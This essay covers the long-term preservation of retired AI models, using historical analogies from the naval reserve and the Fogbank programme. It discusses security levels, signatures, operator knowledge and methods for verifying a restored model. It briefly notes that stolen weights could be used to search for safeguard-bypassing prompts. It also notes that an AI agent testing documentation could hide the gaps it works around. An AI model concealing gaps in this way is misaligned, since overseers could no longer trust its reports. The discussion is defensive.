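The five security levels in RAND's report are still the usual way to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 4 the standard operations of leading state hackers. Level 5 should plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at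 level 5.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with a thousand skilled people, years to work and up to $1 billion. The speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3, but said this was a personal estimate because developers don't publish the information.

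These levels are an incomplete guide for an archive, because RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights and left out tampering and loss. An archive could therefore score very well even if its owner had lost the key. The draft standard of 2026 also aims to keep models unaltered and available, but it concentrates on models that developers are still training and using.

### What developers and lawmakers require after retirement

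Anthropic doesn't mention encryption, access or keys in its promise to preserve its models' weights. Naming the exact defences could help a thief, but the company could state which security level applies without revealing much.

The developers' general safety frameworks are a better guide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists frameworks dated 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. RAND described such documents as matching safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. The 2026 draft standard similarly covers models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. Retiring a model doesn't make it less capable, so on this reasoning the developer should guard it as carefully after retirement as before. A developer could remove any doubt by stating that a retired model keeps its security level until a formal review lowers it.

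The Commission released the European code in July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to protect their most advanced models along "the entire model lifecycle". They must keep protecting a model after retiring it, until they publish the weights or securely delete them.

According to the European Commission, the security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A retired model can therefore become exempt when someone else releases a better one for download. Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, was close to the best American models when it was released, so it has probably exempted most of the models that American developers had retired by then.

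A model can be worse than another at mathematics but better at persuasion, and the wording leaves unclear whether being better in one area is enough for the duty to continue. The rule also makes deletion slightly more attractive, because a developer that deletes a recently retired model is free of the duty at once, while one that keeps it must pay for security until an open model overtakes it. That cost is small for files in a vault.

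California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. "Unreleased" most naturally means unpublished, which would include the weights of a retired closed model. The law leaves each developer to choose its own level of security. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has drafted template wording for a framework based on both SB 53 and the European code, so one document may serve for both.

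### Why old signatures need renewing

A fingerprint can reveal tampering only if it is genuine. An intruder who can replace the weights may be able to replace the recorded fingerprint too. To guard against this, the archivist signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature can be trusted as long as nobody else can work out the private key.

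A digital signature may not stay secure for the life of the archive. RSA, a widely used signature system, depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. In 2010 a 1024-bit RSA key was still acceptable for many purposes, but the standards agency NIST disallowed such keys for new signatures after 2013. Researchers have continued to factor larger test numbers, including one of 829 bits in February 2020. Someone who factored a 1024-bit key used in 2010 could sign altered files and give the signature any date.

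Current encryption has not failed. Modern systems use RSA keys of 2048 bits or more, which are far harder to factor than 1024-bit ones. An archive would normally encrypt the weights themselves with a cipher such as AES, which doesn't depend on factoring. Anthropic has announced that Claude found a new attack on AES, but it works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one. Claude also found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A newer design is therefore not automatically safer, and an archivist might do well to sign each fingerprint with two unrelated schemes.

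Renewing a signature is simple if it happens in time:

1. While the old signature scheme is still sound, the archivist checks the old signature and recomputes the fingerprint.
2. The archivist signs the fingerprint, the old signature and the date together, using a stronger scheme.
3. An independent timestamping service confirms the date.

If the archivist renews a signature after the old one can be forged, the new one shows only that the file hasn't changed since the renewal. Publishing the file's fingerprint when the model retires gives extra protection, because an intruder would have to alter everybody else's record of it as well. The method for computing fingerprints can also become weak, so the archivist should replace it on the same schedule as the signatures.

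A developer can re-encrypt its own copies with a better cipher, but a thief who already has an encrypted copy can keep it and wait for the old cipher to be broken. So the encryption the developer chooses at the start has to last as long as the weights need to stay secret.

### When an open model overtakes a retired one

How long that is depends partly on other developers. The European exemption and the case for releasing old models both rest on the argument that people can already download something stronger. Where that argument holds, as it mostly does for cyberattacks and weapons, a developer does not need to keep the most expensive security forever. It could guard a model at level 4 for the first two or three years, then move it to cheaper security.

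Trade secrets can last longer. A developer may build several generations of models on similar designs, so the weights of an old model could help a competitor work out how the company builds its new ones. They could also help an attacker, because prompts that defeat one model's safeguards sometimes work on related models. Someone with the old weights could search for such prompts without the developer noticing. This concern fades as the designs diverge, but only the developer can judge when that has happened.

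Customers' fine-tuned versions need secrecy for a different reason. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a version that a hospital or law firm paid for may contain private records. Those records remain just as private after a stronger model is released elsewhere.

The possibility that an old model has undiscovered abilities is harder to weigh. The European code recognises that further training, new tools or more computing power can change what a model can do, and a thief could add all three. But people could make the same improvements to an open model, which would usually already be more capable. The concern is strongest for a model with an unusual skill that general tests would miss, such as GPT-4o's hold on its users.

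Together these reasons justify keeping a closed model secret for longer than the European code requires, but they don't justify unlimited spending. A disconnected drive, a split key and a short list of authorised people cost very little to maintain, so a developer has little to gain by giving them up, even when the model is obsolete.

Stronger open models don't reduce the danger of tampering. A hospital that asks for an old model back to check a result it published years earlier needs to know that nobody has altered the weights, even if they have long been public. The developer can stop paying to keep the weights secret once secrecy has lost its value, but it has to keep their signatures current for as long as anyone might want to run the model.

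## Keeping people who know how the model runs

A developer could preserve a model's weights, serving stack and decryption key and still have nobody left who knows how to run it. The navy guarded against a similar loss by leaving officers aboard its laid-up ships, but many accounts describe those officers as pensioners and invalids with little wish to go back to sea. The prediction that caretakers of stored models will lose competence rests largely on these accounts.

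### The officers who stayed aboard

The five standing officers held their warrants for the life of the ship. While she was in reserve, according to Historic Naval Fiction, the dockyard kept them on its Ordinary books and employed them to maintain her. At sea, the boatswain looked after the rigging and sails, the gunner the guns and powder, the carpenter the hull and masts, and the purser the provisions. The yard took most of this ashore when it laid a ship up, so of these four, only the carpenter still had his main responsibility on board.

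The navy examined gunners before giving them a warrant. *Royal Navy Gunners in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* (Cole, 2009) describes an examination before a mathematical master and three experienced gunners. A candidate had to be a good seaman, know how much powder each gun needed, and be able to read, write and do arithmetic. In a sample of ten successful candidates, all had spent at least four years at sea. But passing the examination gave no assurance that a gunner would still be fit thirty years later.

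The cook had to be a pensioner of the Chest at Greenwich, a fund for injured seamen. *Regulations and Instructions for the Cook* (2016), a modern transcription of the naval rules, gives him charge of the steep-tub, in which salt meat soaked before cooking, and requires him to secure it in bad weather, so the rule covered ships at sea. A disabled cook was therefore normal in the navy and no sign that it was neglecting a laid-up ship.

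The peacetime rules of 1805, as RootsWeb reproduces them, added seamen to laid-up ships. A 100-gun ship had 36, about one for every eighteen men in her peacetime crew, and a 74-gun ship had 26. The rules also put a master, an officer who specialised in navigation, in charge of each division of ships at a port. These masters came from the senior part of the masters' list, so they were experienced and probably not young. The purser could live ashore within a set distance of the port, and no longer had to keep a deputy or servant aboard.

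The seamen were to be "rated able for 6 calendar months". "Able" was a grade of skill, above ordinary seaman and landsman, so the rule most naturally means that beginners did not qualify. It did not require good health, so an old or infirm man with the rating could still qualify. The rule also came about sixty years after the review that gave the caretakers their bad reputation, and it sets out who should have been aboard, so the actual crews may have been different.

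### How unfit the caretakers were

The main source for the claim is the historian Daniel Baugh, who reported that the wartime review of the 1740s found at least half the warrant officers of laid-up ships unfit to serve anywhere else. Haas quotes Baugh's verdict in *The Royal Dockyards* that the ships seemed to have lasted "in spite of these men rather than because of them".

Haas suspected that sending worn-out officers to laid-up ships later became less common. The detailed record of abuses from Sandwich's 1749 tour of the yards does not mention old or sick warrant officers. The inference is reasonable, since reformers looking for abuses had good reason to mention this one. But the visitors may have thought a laid-up ship suited an old officer, much as the navy thought a galley suited an injured seaman.

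The review also took place in wartime, when the navy needed its fittest officers at sea, so the ones it found in Ordinary were probably worse than the peacetime average. It judged whether they could serve elsewhere, but a caretaker didn't need to be fit for sea. An elderly carpenter could still notice a soft beam and report it, perhaps sooner than a young carpenter would, though he would have had more trouble crawling through the hold every week to check the beams.

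Baugh's finding is good evidence that many caretakers in the 1740s were unfit for sea, but it is unclear how much of the rot was their fault. The Admiralty blamed the neglect at Plymouth on the yard's management, including the Master Attendant, who was in charge of the ships in Ordinary.

The loss of skilled men ashore probably did more harm. A ship's carpenter could find rot, but replacing the planks took a gang of shipwrights. Layoffs that began in the spring of 1748 cut thousands of men and left the yards short of shipwrights and caulkers within about two and a half years.

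The yards also struggled to expand their workforce as fast as the fleet grew. They employed just over 5,000 men in 1754, more than 7,500 in 1775 and more than 9,500 in 1782. Between 1775 and 1782 the workforce grew by about a quarter, while the number of ships of twenty or more guns rose from 271 to nearly 500. Overseas bases did some of the wartime upkeep, which explains part of the gap. But a shipwright's apprenticeship lasted seven years, so a yard that let its shipwrights go in peacetime could not quickly train new ones.

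### A gunner's private notes

William Rivers, the gunner of *Victory* at Trafalgar, kept a notebook that shows how much working knowledge the official rules left out. The regulations told a gunner whose ship was about to be laid up to apply in good time to have her guns and powder taken off. Rivers explained how to go about it, as Cole recounts:

- Empty the made-up cartridges back into the barrels.
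- Unload all but three or four of the guns, and leave those until the ship is in harbour, in case she needs help.
- Sweep the magazine, then sweep it again for three or four days, because the dust keeps settling.
- Give the foreman a list of the remaining stores, and the survey will come sooner.

He also advised gunners to carry as many wads as possible among their scrap rope, which made it easier to get their accounts approved. The Ordnance Office had to approve a gunner's accounts before he could draw his pay.

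Rivers noted that ball cartridges went to the magazine at every port except Portsmouth, where they went to the gun wharf. He gave no reason, and Cole could not find one. A gunner who inherited the notebook would have known where to send the cartridges at Portsmouth but not whether the exception still mattered.

Every gunner needed this kind of knowledge, but Cole knew of only one complete notebook, which probably survived because its owner, Rivers, had been at Trafalgar. The notebook was his private property, and the navy had no system for collecting such notes when a gunner died or retired.

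### What only the operators know

Much of what an engineer needs to run a model is in code, configuration files and manuals. The rest is in the operators' heads, or in old messages that only they would know to look for. Suppose a server can handle 64 requests at once, but the operators have limited it to 48 because long prompts crashed it at higher numbers. The configuration file records the limit but not the reason for it. The operators might also know that answers sometimes break off mid-word when one particular machine overheats, or that an odd-looking patch, which a newcomer could easily delete as clutter, removes spaces from the end of each prompt because the model handles them badly.

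This knowledge may start to fade before a model retires. Anthropic warns on its schedule page that deprecated models "are likely to be less reliable than active models". Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but a plausible one is that its engineers are spending their time on newer models.

How long the knowledge lasts depends on how quickly people leave. If five engineers understand a model and each independently has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all five have gone is about 3% after three years, 14% after five and 57% after ten. These figures are invented and probably optimistic, because colleagues often leave together to start a company, and the ones who stay forget details once they move to another model.

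The people behind GPT-4o show how fast a group can scatter. 量子位 (QbitAI) traced four of them in October 2026:

| Person | Part in GPT-4o | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Alexis Conneau | Conceived the expressive voice | Left OpenAI in 2024; Meta bought his company in 2025 |
| Mira Murati | Presented the model at its launch | Left within months to found Thinking Machines Lab |
| Joanne Jang | Led the team that shaped how models respond to people | Left in April 2026 and co-founded Core Automation |
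| Prafulla Dhariwal | Led the team that built it | Still at OpenAI |

None of this proves that OpenAI has lost the knowledge it needs to run GPT-4o. The team was large, and these four were leaders and designers who may never have operated the servers. OpenAI kept the model in service for about two years after Conneau and Murati left, so it evidently did not need them to run it. The engineers who matter most for a revival are less well known, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice if they left.

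### What happened with Fogbank

The US nuclear weapons programme offers a well-documented modern case of an organisation struggling to repeat its own work. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The work required Fogbank, a secret material that a plant in Tennessee had made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the original factory.

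NNSA recognised the danger at the start and made a sensible plan with three parts, but it carried out all of them badly:

1. It planned to open a new factory in March 2005, to give workers two years to relearn the process. The factory opened about a year late. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over its construction and could not settle a dispute about safety rules.
2. It planned to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. The money ran out after 2003 because NNSA had moved it to other warheads. When work resumed, staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, but they did less testing than planned.
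3. It considered developing a substitute that would be easier to make. NNSA dropped the idea, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, and took it up again only in March 2007, when the final batches turned out to be faulty.

In an earlier review of a different warhead, NNSA warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

The first refurbished W76 was finished a year late, in September 2008, and GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Fixing the Fogbank process cost $22 million and developing the substitute cost $23 million. The remaining $24 million kept an assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

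NNSA disputed part of this account. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied forgetting the recipe and blamed the normal difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, but conceded that the retirements had made the job harder. In another post, the Center argued that the audit showed terrible management rather than a lack of expertise.

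GAO noted that the factory's late start matched the programme's one-year delay almost exactly, so management clearly caused much of the delay. But even a well-run programme would have needed time to relearn the process, as GAO stated that the knowledge had been lost. That loss left the schedule vulnerable to delay, and poor management used up the time meant for relearning.

Better records might not have been enough either. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank came out purer than the original. The warhead needed an impurity that the old process had happened to leave in, so NNSA had to change the new process to put it back. Nobody had documented what the impurity did, and the original workers may not have known, so interviewing them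 before they retired might not have revealed it.

A model could depend on a similar accident. Suppose the serving code always inserted a stray blank line before the user's text, and the developer trained the model with that line in place. An engineer who removed the line while tidying the code years later might get slightly worse answers and no error message. NNSA had dismantled most of its factory, but a developer can store the complete working software, accidents included. Those accidents could still be lost when someone rewrites the software to port the model.

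Rocky Flats, an American plant that made plutonium cores for warheads from 1952 to 1989, left much fuller records than NNSA had for Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes from the plant in a Denver vault, which hold laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings as well as formal reports. However, a newcomer who needs one welding procedure still has to search the boxes for it.

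### What to put in a handover file

A handover file for a retired model should therefore be short enough to use and should concentrate on what the code does not explain.

| Entry | What to write down | What a newcomer might do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | Each command in order, and how long it normally takes | Cancel a slow but healthy start |
| Unusual settings | Why the team chose each value, and what happened at others | "Correct" the value and crash the server |
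| Known faults | How to recognise each fault, and what cures it | Suspect damaged weights and lose days |
| Patches | The problem each patch solved, and how to test whether it still exists | Delete the patch |
| Normal behaviour | Typical speed, memory use and error rate | Ignore a serious problem or chase a harmless one |
| Failed ideas | What the team tried, and why it gave up | Try it again |
| Unexplained habits | Anything the team does without knowing why | Stop doing it |

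The last row is the easiest to leave out, because people don't like to write down that they don't understand their own system. But that row would have covered the Portsmouth cartridges, and it gives a later engineer a list of things to leave alone until the model is running.

A permanent archive group would be a better owner for the file than the model's team, which will move on to the next model, or any one engineer, who may leave. The group also needs some authority. The manager of the W76 programme could see that the factory was late but had no power to fix it. An archivist who can only ask busy engineers for notes will probably get poor ones. The company could require the archivist's approval before it reassigns the last two or three people who know the model.

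The archivist should not approve a file just because it looks complete. Its authors can't easily judge it, because they fill the gaps from memory without noticing. Someone from outside the team has to try to use it:

1. An engineer who has never worked on the model receives the file, the stored software and weights, and a clean machine.
2. The engineer tries to start the model without speaking to the team, and notes every question and every guess.
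3. The team answers by correcting the file. An answer given in conversation would help only that engineer.
4. A second newcomer repeats the attempt with the corrected file.

The newcomer's guesses deserve more attention than their questions. An engineer who gets stuck will ask for help, but a wrong guess can go unnoticed if the model still runs and gives only slightly different answers. The newcomer should therefore compare the model's answers with the saved reference outputs, even in a test of the documentation.

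The best time for this test is the last weeks before retirement, while the original team can still answer questions. If each rebuild took two newcomers two weeks each, a company retiring eight models a year would need 32 engineer-weeks, plus the original teams' time. An AI agent could replace the newcomers at lower cost and, unlike an engineer, could start again with no memory of the last attempt. It would have to log its guesses carefully, because an agent good at working around missing instructions could hide the gaps the test is meant to find.

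### What retirement interviews record

Anthropic already documents its models when they retire, but for a different purpose. It has promised to store a post-deployment report with each model's weights. The report includes an interview with the model about its development and use, any preferences the model expresses about future models, and Anthropic's analysis of its deployment.

In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about being retired were broadly neutral. They included requests for Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial support page.

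Claude 3 Opus was the first model to go through the full process, and its requests went further. It asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to post weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them. Anthropic cautions that a model's answers can be biased by the interview's setting, how much the model trusts the company, and whether it believes the interview is genuine.

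These records may be valuable to historians and to anyone concerned about a model's welfare, but they would hardly help an engineer restart it. The text a model receives doesn't normally include the reason its operators limited a server to 48 requests or which driver kept crashing. Anthropic's analysis of the deployment is more likely to include such facts, but the company's description of the reports does not mention settings, faults or repairs. The company may well keep that information in internal records.

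When Anthropic interviews a model it is retiring, it could also interview the engineers that week. It could have done this for each of the seven models it retired between January and August 2026, and it scheduled an eighth retirement, Claude Sonnet 4.5's, for 30 November. Keeping a model in service preserves the knowledge more reliably, but costs far more than a set of interviews. Subscribers can still use Claude 3 Opus, for example, so somebody has to know how to run it.

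### Lost knowledge in a store with no crew

The comparison with the Ordinary is weaker for people than for records and inspections. A laid-up ship needed caretakers all year round. If they stopped pumping and airing it, the ship suffered damage that an inspector could find, at least if he looked behind the planking. A stored model needs no such daily work. Its files pass their fixity checks whether or not anyone remembers how to run them, so the developer won't notice from these checks that the knowledge has been lost, and will find out only when it needs the model back.

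The navy's caretakers also stayed with their ships and grew old, while a model's engineers leave. The navy could have replaced an unfit carpenter with a fit one at any time, because carpenters' skills applied to every ship. Much of what an engineer knows about a model applies only to that model, so the company can't hire a replacement who already knows it. A shipwright discharged in 1748 could return when the yard had work again, but the company may not be able to rehire a former engineer who now works for a competitor.

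Developers do have one large advantage, because software engineers leave far more writing behind than gunners did, in code histories, fault reports and years of messages. AI agents, which can already help port old software, could search these records for the reason behind a strange setting. A company that deletes old messages after a year or two, as many do for legal reasons, would first have to copy the relevant ones into the model's archive.

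## Bringing a model back and proving it is the same one

A ship coming out of Ordinary had to sail and fight, and nobody minded if it handled a little differently after a refit. A restored model has to work and also behave as it did before. Even an improvement can count as a fault, because a researcher checking an old result needs the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

### The order of work

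The early checks are cheap and point to a specific cause. Later ones cost more and are harder to interpret, because a user who complains of strange answers can't say whether the fault is in the weights, the template or the chip. It therefore makes sense to work in this order:

| Step | What the engineers do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the files | Recompute the fingerprints, verify the signatures and tick off every part in the inventory | A fingerprint doesn't match, a part is missing, or the files belong to a different dated version |
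| 2. Start in isolation | Load the model on a machine with no route to the internet or to customers' data | The engine rejects the weights, tries to download something, or produces gibberish |
| 3. Compare internal numbers | Feed in saved text and compare the model's probabilities with the recorded ones | The numbers differ by far more than the old stack's own variation |
| 4. Compare reference outputs | Generate new answers to the saved prompts, several times each | The answers are fluent but longer, blander or more erratic than before |
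| 5. Test capability and safety | Run the old tests again, then add current attacks | Scores fall by more than the agreed margin, or the model helps with requests it used to refuse |
| 6. Admit a few users | Let in people who knew the model and make it easy to report faults | Users notice problems that every test missed |
| 7. Widen access | Add users in stages, with a quick way to go back | Faults appear only under heavy load or on one type of chip |

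A matching fingerprint doesn't show that a file works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examined compressed model files in public collections and found some that did not work at all. Earlier researchers had asked whether anyone could reproduce such files bit for bit from the originals, not whether the files worked.

The testing software can also be at fault. In an early version of a study, Sarkar reported that models from two Chinese developers were inaccessible. Sarkar's own program turned out to be the more likely cause, because it gave up after 60 seconds and many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. In a later trial, eight of eleven models failed when Sarkar limited them to 1,500 tokens but succeeded with 8,000. Sarkar could not settle the original question because the provider had since retired the models. Engineers restoring a model should first try their tests on one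 they know works.

### Why identical weights give different answers

Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits and round off the rest. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and a model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

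Several things can change that order or the numbers themselves:

- **Batch size.** A server handles several users' requests together, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on how many there are. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.
- **Parallel layout.** Four chips divide a sum into different portions from two chips.
- **Chips and libraries.** A new processor or software version may group the additions differently.
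- **Compression.** Storing each weight in fewer bits, known as quantization, changes the weights slightly before any addition starts.
- **Templates and prompts.** A different template or system prompt gives the model different text to continue.

Batch size and layout mostly add noise, which tends to average out over many questions. Compression and templates are more worrying because they can consistently shift the answers in one direction.

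In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured how much a large open model, Qwen3-235B, varied in its answers to the same prompt. The lab asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times in the same words, at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

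Thinking Machines Lab showed that changes in batch size cause most of the variation, and that the usual calculations for producing an answer are repeatable if the whole batch is the same. Many engineers had blamed chips that finish parallel tasks in an unpredictable order. After the lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

The fix slowed the model down. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the better of two repeatable versions, an increase of about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting the extra time to about 34% in SGLang, another open-source engine. A slowdown of that size would be too much for a busy public service but hardly matters when generating a few thousand reference outputs.

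In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the hardware as well. They ran four small models on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats. BF16, the common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three decimal digits, and FP32 keeps about seven.

When one reasoning model was given the same 500 mathematics problems on different set-ups, its answers differed at some point on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on a contest paper varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in BF16 and did not vary at all in FP32. The nine-point figure overstates the problem because the contest had only 30 questions, so each one changed the score by more than three points. On the 500 problems the standard deviation was about one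 point, which is still large enough to matter to an engineer looking for a fall of two points.

FP32 needs twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues tried storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and results differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems. The team did not test any model above 70 billion weights, so the figures for a retired frontier model could be quite different.

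Given these results, a model ported to new chips shouldn't be expected to match its old outputs word for word, but the original frozen stack can be tested this way if the developer prepares for it. Before retirement, engineers could use the repeatable routines to record a set of reference outputs and note the exact chip and software versions. The same stack should later reproduce every word, and any difference would show that something had changed. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different chip or library version may still give different numbers, so the test can be used only while the old hardware still works.

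### Comparing numbers before words

Two copies of a model can assign similar probabilities to the next word and still write different text. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differed from that word onward.

Engineers can have the restored model read a saved answer instead of writing its own. At each step, the software records the probability the model gave to the saved answer's next token. The old and restored versions read the same text, so an early difference between them can't make the rest of the text diverge. The archive must therefore hold the old probabilities as well as the words, but they take up little space.

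Values saved from inside the original model help engineers locate a fault in the restored copy. Suppose the copy of an 80-layer model closely matches the saved values up to layer 30 but differs widely at layer 31. Rounding errors usually build up gradually, so a sudden jump suggests a mistake in the code for that layer. Engineers should set the tolerance by running the model on the old stack several times under different loads before retirement, because with a guessed limit they may reject a sound copy or accept a faulty one.

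Without saved probabilities, engineers can still use the saved text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm, describes a method for catching a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The tester needs the weights of the genuine model and works as follows:

1. Run each answer through the genuine model and add up how surprising its tokens are, where the surprise of a token is −log(probability).
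2. Subtract the surprise the model would expect from its own writing, and divide by the standard deviation. A typical answer scores near 0.
3. Adjust one temperature setting for the whole batch until the scores balance around zero. This allows for an honest provider's choice of settings.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and compare the count with a limit set from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

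A developer restoring a model could score the model's old answers with the restored weights in the same way. If many of them got unusually low probabilities, something would be wrong.

In tests on 26 honest services, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests and one answer in ten coming from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on the developer's own platform, it never detected the substitution. This failure matters for an archive, where restoring the wrong dated version is a likely mistake. That mistake would affect every answer, though, so it should be easier to detect than a substitution affecting one in ten.

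### What tests of commercial services can contribute

Customers who use open models through other companies already have to ask whether they are getting the model they pay for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared samples of answers from a commercial service with samples from the published weights. They scored two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they had the same token. The test then calculates:

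difference = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The test was tried on changes that included compression and hidden watermarks. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's weights. A few were further from the original than a different model would have been.

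Later researchers found the method less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected 8-bit compression of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. It could also find a large difference between two genuine copies of a model running on different inference software. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the same objection to tests that use a single reference set-up, since an honest provider that changes its system prompt can appear to be cheating. When *API-TAIL* adjusted the older test to tolerate legitimate settings, the test no longer caught any of the one-in-ten substitutions.

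The objection is weaker for a developer restoring its own model, because the developer can use the same prompts and sampling settings as the original service. It applies fully to outsiders who want to check the developer's claim that the restored model is the same one, which is a good reason to publish the settings and some reference outputs.

Simple tests can still catch gross errors cheaply. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100. Models strongly favour certain answers instead of choosing randomly, and these preferences form a kind of fingerprint. At a cost of about 21 cents a model, the test could be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) used 250 requests and told 16 models apart, including members of the same family.

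These tests are better at detecting the wrong model than a small fault in the right one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether a 4-bit copy could be detected in place of a 16-bit one depended on the model and the question. A failed test also doesn't prove that the weights are different. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and ten pairs differed by more than the range expected even for impostors. Some of those providers may have used different weights, but others may have run the same weights in a different way.

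### How many questions a fair test needs

Suppose the old model answered 80% of questions correctly and the engineers want to know whether the restored one has fallen to 78%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real fall. If each version gets its own random set of questions, the number needed per version is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

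The 7.85 comes from the two error rates, and the bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance. A fall to 75% is easier to detect and needs about 1,100 questions per version. Because the difference is squared in the formula, the number of questions needed rises quickly as the fall gets smaller.

Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number a great deal. Some questions are simply hard, and a sound copy will mostly fail on the ones that the original failed. The engineers can ignore every question on which the two versions were both right or both wrong, and count only the gains and losses. The number of questions then depends mainly on how often the versions disagree:

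| How often only one version is right | Questions to detect 80% → 78% | Questions to detect 80% → 75% |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of the time, as with unrelated results | 6,500 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 630 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 310 |

If the original and restored models differ in correctness on 10% of 2,000 questions, a two-point fall in accuracy means the restored model gets about 120 questions wrong that the original got right, and about 80 right that the original got wrong. Listing the questions it newly gets wrong may also show that nearly all of them involve chemistry or long documents.

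This method works only if the archive holds the model's original answer to each question, not just an overall score such as 80%. Sarkar could reanalyse a study after the models were no longer available only because 293 raw outputs survived, and estimated that half the paper would otherwise have been impossible to check. Sarkar also found that two reasonable rules for combining repeated runs gave headline results seven points apart. Engineers should therefore choose their rules before they see the restored model's results, especially if a manager is waiting for it to pass.

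Sarkar's resampling method can be adapted to scores more complicated than right or wrong. A computer draws a random set of prompts from the original list, allowing repeats, and scores both versions on the same set. After thousands of draws, the spread of the differences between their scores shows how much those differences depend on the choice of prompts.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two versions are the same. A test with 50 questions would miss most faults, so a careless developer could pass by testing very little. An equivalence test requires the developer to show that any difference is small. The developer first states the largest difference it would accept, such as two percentage points either way. The restored model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside those limits. If the versions disagree on 10% of questions and are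 truly equal on average, about 2,100 questions give an 80% chance of passing. With a limit of one point, the same chance requires about 8,600 questions.

### Faults that the tests missed

Even a large test can miss a serious fault, as Anthropic discovered with models in full service. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces weeks of complaints to three separate faults in how the company ran Claude.

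The first began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change sent more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% two days later. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

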